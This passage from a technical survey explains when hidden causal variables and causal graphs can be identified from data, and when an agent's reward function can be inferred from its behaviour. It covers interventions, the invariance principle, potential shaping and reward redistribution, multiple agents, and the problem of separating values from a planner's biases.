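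Even the last level leaves the units unnamed. Moran and Aragam point out that "size" might mean physical size, file size or population size, and that researchers usually need labels or other outside information to connect a recovered variable with a human concept.

### Auxiliary variables

One kind of extra evidence is a second variable u recorded with each observation, such as the time when the picture was taken or the laboratory where it was taken. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) assumed that the latent variables are independent once u is known, and that their distributions change with u while g stays the same.

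The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in one laboratory, but size has variance 4 in another. After the 45-degree rotation, r₁ and r₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second laboratory, so they are not independent there and the rotated model breaks the assumption. If only the average size differed between the laboratories, the rotated variables would still be independent with variance 1, and the ambiguity would remain.

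For nonlinear mixing, the proof uses the same kind of cancellation as the log-odds argument for classifiers. The log density of x equals the log density of z plus a term for how much g stretches or compresses space at that point. That term does not depend on u, so it cancels when we compare two values of u:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀).

Khemakhem and colleagues assumed an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and many other common distributions. In this family, the part of the log density that changes with u is a weighted sum of fixed functions of z, called sufficient statistics, and u affects only the weights. For a normal variable, the statistics are z and z². If two models fit the data for every u, and the weights vary in enough independent ways, an invertible linear map and a shift turn one model's statistics into the other's.

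When only the means of normal variables vary, the statistic is z itself, so the evidence determines only a linear mixture of the latent variables, as in the rotation example. Moran and Aragam explain that families with more statistics allow single variables to be recovered. But this requires assuming that the latent variables are independent given u, which rules out direct causal links between them.

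### Paired views

Another source of evidence is a pair of observations that share some latent values. For example, two pictures might show the same object and differ only in its colour. A researcher can then train an encoder to give the same output for both pictures while keeping as much information as possible.

An output that depended on colour would differ between the two pictures, so the encoder has to leave colour out. An encoder that always returned 0 would also give matching outputs, but it would discard information it could have kept. The only solutions left are invertible functions of all the unchanged variables, such as shape and size.

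This recovers shape and size only as a block, because any invertible scrambling of the two is equally unaffected by colour. More views can split the block up. If a set of views shares only one latent variable, then by the same argument that variable can be recovered on its own, up to an invertible function.

The variables that change are harder to recover, and Yao and colleagues prove that they are not identifiable in general. In the example, the sum of colour and size would serve as well as colour, because anyone who knows the size can subtract it. The further assumption that colour is independent of the unchanged variables rules out this sum, because it depends on size.

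Pairs are easy to produce when a computer can recolour or distort an image, but not in most other settings. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) object in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that such data require direct control over the latent variables. A biologist usually can't observe the same cell both with and without a gene knockout, but can compare a treated population with an untreated one.

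### Interventions on one latent variable

An intervention changes how a variable arises and leaves the mechanisms of the other variables alone. A hard intervention cuts the variable off from its parents, while a soft one only alters their influence. Suppose z₁ causes z₂, with

z₁ = ν₁ and z₂ = z₁ + ν₂,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are independent standard normal noise. Apart from a constant, the log density is −½[z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²], with one term for each mechanism.

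An intervention that raises the variance of z₁ to 4 changes only the first term, which becomes z₁²/4. The log density therefore changes by ⅜z₁² plus a constant. The stretching term for g cancels here too, so we can calculate this difference from the observations. With linear mixing, the difference varies only along the direction that measures z₁.

If we instead intervene on z₂ by replacing it with independent standard normal noise, the log density changes by ½z₁² − z₁z₂, which varies in two directions. We can tell which intervention acted on a variable without parents by counting these directions, even if nobody recorded the targets.

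As Moran and Aragam explain, Squires and colleagues used this idea in 2023. The Squires method finds a latent variable without parents, accounts for it, and repeats the procedure on the rest. This recovers the causal graph when the mixing and causal links are linear and there is one hard intervention on each latent variable. Squires and colleagues also proved that if each intervention targets only one latent variable, every latent variable needs an intervention.

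Buchholz et al. extended the result to nonlinear mixing, provided the latent variables z are normally distributed and their causal links are linear. The differences between log densities are then quadratic in z, which determines z up to a linear map, so the linear method can be applied to recover the variables. Von Kügelgen et al. and Varici et al. allowed the causal links to be nonlinear too, but required two hard interventions on each latent variable. They recovered each variable up to an invertible function.

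### The invariance principle

The arguments about views and interventions all rely on a property of a group of latent variables that stays the same across several data sets but would change if any other variable were added to the group. Yao and colleagues built a general theorem on this observation and showed that it implies 30 existing results.

For paired views, the property is the exact value of the shared variables. For interventions, it can be the distribution of the variables that the intervention's target does not affect. In a time series where actions disturb only some latent variables, it is how the undisturbed ones depend on the previous moment.

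The theorem requires the encoder's outputs for a group to have the same property in every relevant data set and to keep all the information about the group. Such an encoder recovers the group as a block, or the individual variable if the group contains only one. If the mixing function and decoder are also polynomials of the same finite degree, the recovered variables differ from the true ones only by a linear map and a shift. Yao and colleagues derive earlier results by identifying what stays the same, for which latent variables and across which data sets. The theorem does not directly cover the auxiliary-variable results.

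The theorem requires the shared property to fail for any function that involves a variable outside the group, and much of the difficulty lies in this condition. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and an intervention meant to change z₂ leaves its distribution unchanged. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same distribution before and after, just as z₁ does, and the rotation problem returns. The condition is easy to check for paired views. When only distributions stay the same, the intervention must make a large enough difference of the right kind, and confirming this requires some knowledge of the latent variables.

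Yao and colleagues tested whether the interventions have to be causally possible. They simulated a chain in which z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃. Then they gave z₂ a new distribution but let z₃ keep responding to the old value of z₂, which no real intervention could do, so the distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same. An encoder trained to match distributions captured 86% of the variance in z₁ and 87% in z₃, but only 6.5% in z₂. The method recovered z₁ and z₃ because their distributions stayed the same, and it didn't matter that the change to z₂ was causally impossible.

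They also applied the principle to videos of ants to estimate how a chemical affects grooming. In one of two training set-ups, a penalty on differences in prediction error between experiments reduced the average bias in the estimated effect from 100% of the true effect to 20%. Making the penalty too strong reduced accuracy. Since nobody knows the true latent variables in the videos, the results show that the penalty is useful, but not that the encoder recovered those variables.

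In practice, models are made to keep information through a training task, such as rebuilding the input or matching pairs of views. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined several such tasks with causal constraints on a benchmark called CausalVerse. How well a constraint worked depended strongly on the task. The identifiability theorems give little guidance on choosing a task, because they assume that training has already fully met both the causal constraints and the requirement to keep information.

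### Variables without a graph, and a graph without variables

Even when every latent variable is recovered perfectly, the causal graph may remain unknown. In the example where z₂ = z₁ + ν₂, z₂ has variance 2. The same joint distribution arises if z₂ has variance 2 and causes z₁, with z₁ equal to half of z₂ plus independent noise with variance ½. Someone who observed both variables directly but never intervened could not tell which one causes the other.

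An intervention on z₁ would show whether z₁ causes z₂, because it changes the distribution of z₂ only if it does. Interventions can therefore help recover both the variables and the causal graph. To recover the variables, we need only something that stays the same, as the experiment with the impossible intervention showed, but recovering the graph requires a real intervention or an assumption about the form of the causal mechanisms. Even then, soft interventions may reveal only which variables are ancestors of which, not which links are direct.

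Recovering the causal graph can also require less evidence than recovering the hidden variables. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, studies the case where the causal variables are observed and their noise terms are hidden. Recovering the noise terms by nonlinear ICA usually requires a number of environments that grows with the number of variables. Montagna proves that two environments besides the original are enough to recover the graph, however many variables there are. The proof allows nonlinear mechanisms but assumes that they stay the same across environments and that the noise is normally distributed, with different variances in each environment.

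Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the observed variables. Its zeros show which direct causal links are absent. We need only its pattern of zeros at a single point to recover the graph, though we would need J everywhere to recover the noise terms. Montagna uses the point where every noise term equals its mean. Comparing the curvature of the log density there between the original environment and each of the other two gives two matrices, JᵀΩ₁J and JᵀΩ₂J, where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are diagonal. If the ratios of their corresponding diagonal entries all differ, J is determined up to the order and scale of its rows. Rescaling the rows doesn't move any zeros, and only one order is possible because causal graphs contain no loops.

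### Environments where several mechanisms change

Experimenters who don't yet know the latent variables can hardly target just one of them, so researchers have tried to do without clean, single-variable interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces this work from single interventions with unknown targets, through soft interventions, to interventions on several unknown latent variables at once and general shifts in distribution.

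Jin and Syrgkanis gave the first guarantee for environments in which every mechanism may change, as long as the graph and the mixing function stay the same. They assume linear mixing, linear causal links, and noise terms with different distributions, of which at most one is normal. With d latent variables, d sufficiently varied environments determine the whole graph. If each environment instead contained a soft intervention on a single variable, the number needed in the worst case would grow as d². Varied environments reduce the number needed because each one provides information about many mechanisms.

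But some of the latent variables remain mixed. Suppose z₁ causes z₂, z₂ has no children, and the strength of the link differs between environments:

z₂ = aₑz₁ + ν₂.

Suppose z₂ = aₑz₁ + ν₂, and let z₂′ = z₂ + z₁. Then z₂′ = (aₑ + 1)z₁ + ν₂, which has the same form, graph and noise as z₂. No collection of soft interventions can show whether a unit represents z₂ or z₂′. A hard intervention on z₂ could, because it would make z₂ independent of z₁, while z₂′ would still depend on z₁.

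In general, a latent variable can remain mixed with any parent that is also a parent of all its children. If z₂ had a child that z₁ did not directly affect, replacing z₂ by z₂′ would add an arrow from z₁ to that child, and the graph would no longer match. Jin and Syrgkanis call such mixing the surrounded-node ambiguity, and prove that no method can remove it with soft interventions alone.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, obtained the same degree of recovery for nonlinear mixing. Their interventions can be soft, affect several latent variables at once, and have unknown targets. In the simpler of their two models, each latent variable is a function of its parents plus normal noise. If a latent variable zᵢ has no children, it enters the log density only through the term −(zᵢ − f(parents))²/2σ². The second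 derivative of this term with respect to zᵢ is constant, so all third derivatives that involve zᵢ at least twice are zero. A variable with children generally lacks this property if its effects on them are nonlinear. Ng and colleagues use this difference to find a variable with no children, identify its parents, and repeat the process on the remaining variables.

The theorem requires many environments, at least 3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1, where n is the number of latent variables and s is the number without children. e and t are the numbers of links and triangles in an undirected version of the graph, which also links any two parents of the same child. A chain of three latent variables needs 14 environments, and ten latent variables with every possible link need 284. The functions also cannot all be linear, because the third derivatives would then be zero for every variable. Ng and colleagues tested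 the theory only in simulations with three latent variables, and the results matched its predictions.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) requires a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables, because each environment can intervene on many variables at once. For any two latent variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. For instance, 1,000 latent variables can be numbered in binary using ten digits. For each digit, one environment intervenes on the variables with a 1 in that place and another on those with a 0. This takes 20 environments, while intervening on one variable at a time would take 1,000. The experimenter doesn't have to know the targets or choose them this way, as long as the condition on pairs holds.

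Lee and colleagues assume linear mixing, so each latent variable moves the observations in one direction. Each intervention holds its target variables at fixed values, removing their noise and the influence of their parents. Those variables' directions then disappear from the variation in the data. The method isolates each latent variable's direction by comparing which directions remain in different combinations of environments. It recovers the variables up to order and scale, along with the graph and the intervention targets.

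The method also needs data collected without interventions at two noise levels, and the ratio of the two noise variances must be different for each latent variable. Under these assumptions, Lee and colleagues can bound the errors for a finite sample, whereas most theorems in this area assume that the distributions are known exactly. They suggest that experiments perturbing several genes at once could provide suitable data. Their interventions reasonably model switching a process off completely, but not a drug that only weakens the effect of one process on another.

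## Recovering a reward function from behaviour

An agent's goals are hidden causes too, and its actions are their visible effects. Economists try to infer what workers value from the jobs they accept, and engineers try to infer what makes driving good from watching expert drivers. Both usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics that give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 t steps from now is worth γᵗ today. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

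Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an agent's policy, whereas reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy for a given reward function. It requires an assumption, called a behavioural model, about how an agent's reward leads to its actions. If this model is wrong, a researcher can infer the wrong goals however much data they have. Even a researcher who knows the right model, the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact policy usually can't tell what the reward function is.

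Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set includes every constant reward, because if all transitions give the same reward, every policy receives the same total and is therefore optimal. A constant reward is thus consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell excluded such uninformative answers by looking for a reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule chooses among the candidate rewards, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence for the rule.

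### Potential shaping

Ruling out constant rewards still leaves a large ambiguity. Suppose an agent chooses at each step which of two states, A or B, to be in next. Moves always succeed and carry no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.5. The first reward function gives 1 for arriving in B or staying there, and 0 otherwise.

Now give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This change is potential shaping. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, it produces a second reward function:

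| Move | First reward | Added amount | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The first function suggests that the agent likes being in B. The second suggests that it likes entering B, dislikes being there, and dislikes leaving even more.

The agent still makes the same choices. Under the first reward, the best plan from either state is to choose B forever, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Choosing A once and then following the best plan is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, which is 1 less. Under the second reward, choosing B forever is still best, and is worth 3 − ½ − ¼ − … = 2 from A and −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2 from B. Choosing A first is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 from A and −4 + ½ × 2 = −3 from B, which is again 1 less in each state. The advantage of an action is its value minus the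 value of the state, and shaping leaves all the advantages unchanged.

The same cancellation happens in every Markov decision process. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition dynamics.

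An imperfect agent can also behave the same way under both rewards. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), the same function that turns a classifier's scores into label probabilities. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 1, an advantage gap of 1 gives log-odds of 1, so the agent chooses B about 73% of the time from either state under both rewards. The two common versions of this model give the same log-odds in this example. In one, the agent judges actions as if it will behave optimally afterwards. In the other, it maximises its reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its own choices.

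### Everything that fits one noisy policy

For the version with the entropy bonus, we can write down every reward function that fits. Suppose that the reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, and that β = 1. The log probability of an action is then its advantage, which rearranges to

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here π is the policy, v(s) is the agent's expected future total from state s, and E averages over the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every function v gives a reward that produces the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. Changing v is potential shaping with the sign of the potential reversed.

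Counting the unknowns and constraints gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves n rewards free. The two-state example has four rewards and two log-odds, so two rewards remain free.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, but its payoffs include random shocks that the researcher can't see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, the choice probabilities satisfy the same equations as those of an agent with an entropy bonus. The researcher therefore can't tell from records of states and actions which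 of the two explains why behaviour looks random, but both lead to the same conclusions about the reward.

Cao and colleagues worked with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the characterisation to general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping, except on state-action pairs that the agent has zero probability of visiting. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, and these changes are the same whatever the true weights are.

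### What other kinds of data determine

Rewards are also commonly inferred by showing people two stretches of behaviour and asking which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of evidence, behaviour or comparisons, would determine about the reward with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an action can lead to either of two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other can leave the average the same, and only the average affects the value of the action. They call this change S′-redistribution.

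| Data | What can still vary in the reward function |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy of a softmax agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions only |
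| Noiseless rankings of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions; overall scale, and in some environments much more |
| Noiseless rankings of gambles over whole trajectories | As for softmax comparisons of whole trajectories, and also overall scale |

The first row covers many different rewards. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses B might gain 1 or 1,000 by doing so. A new reward keeps the same actions optimal if there is a value function Ψ(s) such that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the old optimal actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others.

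At the other extreme, softmax comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible transition. A fragment can be a single move, which can be compared with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. With β = 1, a person prefers the move from A to B over the empty fragment 73% of the time under the first reward function and 95% of the time under the second. Skalse and colleagues point out that this strong result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. If people compare only whole trajectories that always start in A, shaping by Φ(B) = 4 is undetectable again, because it changes each total by −Φ(A) = 0.

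### Why noisy comparisons can be more informative

Noisy comparisons determine more about a reward function than noiseless ones. Suppose an episode ends after one action. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its average reward is 1.5. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but the risky action would average only 0.75 and the safe one would be better. Someone who ranks outcomes without error gives identical answers in both cases, so the rankings don't determine the optimal action.

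A softmax judge with β = 1 prefers the top outcome to the safe one 88% of the time when the top outcome's reward is 3, and 62% of the time when it is 1.5. A researcher can therefore infer the size of the difference in reward from how often the judge makes mistakes. This only works if the mistakes follow the softmax formula and the researcher knows β, and estimating the frequencies requires many answers to the same question. Disagreement among several people can be mistaken for this kind of noise.

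Choices between gambles can reveal the strength of a preference even without noise. For example, a perfectly consistent person could be asked to choose between 1 for certain and an even chance of 3 or 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result on expected utility shows that choices between gambles determine the totals up to scale and an added constant.

### Matching evidence to uses

Skalse and colleagues treat both data sources and uses as functions of the reward. A source f is adequate for a use g if g is identifiable from the data f provides, that is, if f determines g. This relation places sources and uses in a single ordering, with f before g. If a quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is anything computed from it.

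Finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from requires very little information about the reward function. Optimal behaviour, softmax behaviour, softmax comparisons and numerical scores for whole trajectories all provide enough. Noiseless rankings of trajectory fragments provide too little in some environments, as the example of the risky action shows.

Some sources are incomparable, meaning that each rules out reward functions the other allows, so combining them always reduces the ambiguity. For example, redistribution changes the totals of whole trajectories but not the values of state-action pairs. Shaping changes those values, but some shaping leaves the totals the same. In practice the gain may be small, because most common sources share much of their ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same.

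### Using the reward somewhere else

Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour in the same environment can copy the policy. The main reason to infer a reward is to predict or produce good behaviour when conditions change. An economist who wants to know how investors would respond to a new tax needs to know their preferences, because their current behaviour is a response to current taxes.

Ambiguity that was harmless in the original environment can matter a great deal here. Suppose a researcher observes the two-state agent with a discount factor of 0.5, infers the second reward function, and gives it to a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in B forever now brings a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while leaving for A brings a single penalty of 4. The new agent therefore leaves B and never returns, although under the first reward function it would stay there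 at any discount factor.

New dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose an action leads to B or A with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for arriving in A. Redistribution can change these rewards to −9 for B and 10 for A, because the average is still 0.5. If the probability of reaching B rises to 0.6, the average is 0.6 under the true reward but −1.4 under the redistributed one. We can get any new average L by setting the reward to 5L − 2 for B and 3 − 5L for A.

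Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem based on this idea. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target function L(s, a), some redistribution of the true reward has expected values equal to L under the new dynamics, for every state and action where the dynamics changed. If data from the old environment can't distinguish a reward from its redistributions, they can't rule this one out. The theorem doesn't show that learning algorithms tend to choose such rewards.

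The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it, but shaping still causes a problem. The term γE[v(s′)] is an average over the old dynamics, so it generally doesn't cancel under new ones.

### Observing the agent in a second setting

The change of discount factor that spoiled the prediction can also serve as evidence. Under the second reward, the log-odds of choosing B are 3 − 4γ. They are 1 when γ is 0.5 and 3 when γ is 0, while under the first reward they are always 1. A second softmax agent with the same reward but no concern for the future would therefore reveal which of the two functions is correct. (An optimal agent would not, since it would choose B under both.)

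It would also rule out all the other candidates, up to a constant. Suppose the researcher finds log-odds of 1 at both discount factors.

1. The agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so going to B must pay 1 more than going to A from either state.
2. For the agent with γ = 0.5, the log-odds are this same difference plus half the difference in value between B and A. They are also 1, so the two states have equal value.
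3. Going to A leads to the same place from both states, and the agent is equally likely to choose it in both. Equal values therefore mean that it pays the same from both.

The reward for going to A must then be some constant c, and the reward for going to B must be c + 1. We cannot infer c from any behaviour, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice.

Cao and colleagues proved that a reward function can be identified up to a constant from the policies of two agents that share it, if their discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown value function, v₁ or v₂. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. The agents differ enough if these equations leave only a constant undetermined.

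In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into one that a researcher can check directly. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the matrix of the linear equations must have rank 2n − 1. When only the discount factor differs, the condition means that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value for every action, so the actions must differ enough in where they lead.

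The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, where the matrix had the required rank of 35. It also held in a grid of 100 squares, either with two levels of random movement or with two discount factors, and the recovered rewards matched the true ones up to a constant. The agents in these experiments were softmax agents, so the experiments check the algebra but don't test whether the softmax model describes real behaviour.

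The learner may also be able to design the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory permits. Few researchers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied choosing from a fixed list of environments. They showed that picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

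A reward that can be recovered exactly in theory can still be hard to recover in practice. If the second discount factor in the example is 0.49 instead of 0, the second reward predicts log-odds of 1.04 instead of 1, or a choice frequency of 73.9% instead of 73.1%. Telling these frequencies apart takes a great many observations. The rank condition is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version that leaves a margin for them.

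The researcher must also know the discount factors. In the two-agent toy problem of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. In the study's other problems, only the true discount factors fitted the data.

Observing one agent before a known deadline can replace observing a second agent. If there is no terminal reward, the softmax agent considers only the immediate reward at the last step before a task ends, so its log-odds are 1 under the first reward and 3 under the second. Cao and colleagues proved that changes in one agent's behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state, and its action sequences must differ enough in how long they keep it in each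 state.

This argument needs a reward that stays the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) explains that if the reward can change, the value function can be chosen freely at every step. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that always finds a reward function with the fewest possible changes. The researcher has to know already whether the true reward changes rarely.

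### Preferences that no behaviour reveals

Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify a reward function. Suppose an agent enjoys sunny days but can't affect the weather. Its total enjoyment of the sun is the same whatever it does, so this preference never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues proved that whenever part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, the reward can't be identified from any number of agents, even up to a constant.

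This often doesn't matter. For example, a preference about the weather has no effect on behaviour as long as nobody can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore asked when every reward that fits the behaviour of two agents also gives the right policy in a third environment. This happens exactly when observing an agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further.

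Researchers tested this in a grid with 400 states where wind pushes the agent. After they observed four agents under different wind distributions, observing more agents gave them no more information. The reward they inferred was wrong, but it produced the correct policy under a new wind distribution.

A second test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant required the matrix to have rank 799, but its rank was only 552. The data came from two environments with small productivity shocks (volatility 0.02 and 0.04), yet the inferred reward predicted the firm's behaviour when the volatility was 0.6. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities (sales, depreciated capital and investment) made it identifiable exactly, not just up to a constant.

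### Assumptions in place of a second setting

Researchers who have data from only one setting need an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit. Magnac and Thesmar's solution was to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known, for example that it is 0. The formula for that action then contains no unknown reward:

0 = log π(a₀ | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

These equations have exactly one solution for v, which gives the rewards for all the other actions. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the action with the known reward is replacement, because the model includes the price of a new engine. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every softmax policy is consistent with some reward that satisfies it.

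Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Cao and colleagues showed that, if moves are deterministic, the behaviour of one softmax agent determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

A third approach is to choose a reward by a mathematical criterion. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and bounds the error in estimating it from a finite sample. The paper presents this reward as a standard representative of those that fit, and it need not be the true one.

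The choice of assumption makes no difference in the setting where the data came from, but it can change the predictions elsewhere. Here are three assumptions applied to the two-state agent, which chooses B with log-odds of 1 at a discount factor of 0.5:

| Assumption | A to A | A to B | B to B | B to A | Predicted choice of B at discount 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to A pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
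| Staying put pays 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Reward depends only on the current state (0 in A) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The first two assumptions fit any softmax policy in this environment, so no behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5 could be evidence against them. The third is partly testable, because it implies that the log-odds of choosing B are the same from both states. The agent passes that test, but its reward may still depend on which state it moves to next.

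## Separating values from beliefs and mistakes

The results so far about inferring rewards assume that the researcher knows the agent's behavioural model, which describes how its reward leads to its actions. Nobody knows this model for people. Someone who doesn't save for retirement may not care about old age, may expect to die young, or may keep putting it off. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to infer the behavioural model as well as the reward.

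*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and reason from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but each leads to the same call when paired with a different belief about who will win.

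### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann call the function that turns a reward into a policy a planner. It contains all of a person's rationality, biases and errors. A hypothesis is now a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward, and the evidence is the policy p(R). Their argument has five steps.

1. Suppose the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never come up. Watching for longer then adds nothing.

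2. Every reward is compatible with this policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The reward is therefore completely unidentifiable.

3. Preferring simple hypotheses does not help. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy, by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But short programs can also turn the policy into some absurd pairs. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of 0 for everything. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

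4. For any pair that fits, a perverse planner with the negative of the reward fits too. The perverse planner treats each reward as the original planner would treat its negative, so the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes very little code, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

5. The split that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the last step. They argue that a reasonable split has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so choosing a split requires information that the policy does not contain.

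The main conclusion does not depend on this conjecture. If the reasonable split were as simple as the absurd ones, a preference for simplicity would still not select it. Only the stronger claim, that simplicity counts against the reasonable split, depends on step 5. Steps 3 and 4 do assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program only if they already knew that answer.

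Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the absurd pairs described above, but not the perverse pair from step 4, whose planner and reward are each about as complex as the originals.

The methods that worked when the behavioural model was known also can't rule out the perverse pair. In the two-state example, an agent that gains 1 for arriving in B and always follows the best plan behaves exactly like one that loses 1 for arriving in B and always follows the worst plan. Their behaviour still matches under any other discount factor or dynamics, so observing a second setting can't separate them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that theories with identical predictions keep the same relative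 probability whatever data arrive. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting the agent, but an assistant that adopted the wrong pair would work directly against the agent.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most inverse reinforcement learning excludes the perverse planner by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors.

A preference for rational planners does not exclude all the absurd pairs of planner and reward. If a person's reward is 1 for whatever they actually do, their behaviour is perfectly optimal. This preference therefore favours the conclusion that the person never makes mistakes and wants exactly what they get. Avoiding this conclusion requires an assumption about rewards as well, for example that they depend on only a few features of the outcome.

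Even then, the assumption works only if people's errors are random. If someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, a model that assumes random errors will treat it as a preference. To deal with this, researchers have built models of particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021 and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the model improved.

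### Learning about mistakes where the reward is known

We could also learn the planner from tasks where we know what people want, such as games with cash prizes, and then use it to infer their rewards in other tasks. Knowing the reward removes the ambiguity within the original tasks. If we knew that Alice wanted money, we could infer something about her beliefs from her call.

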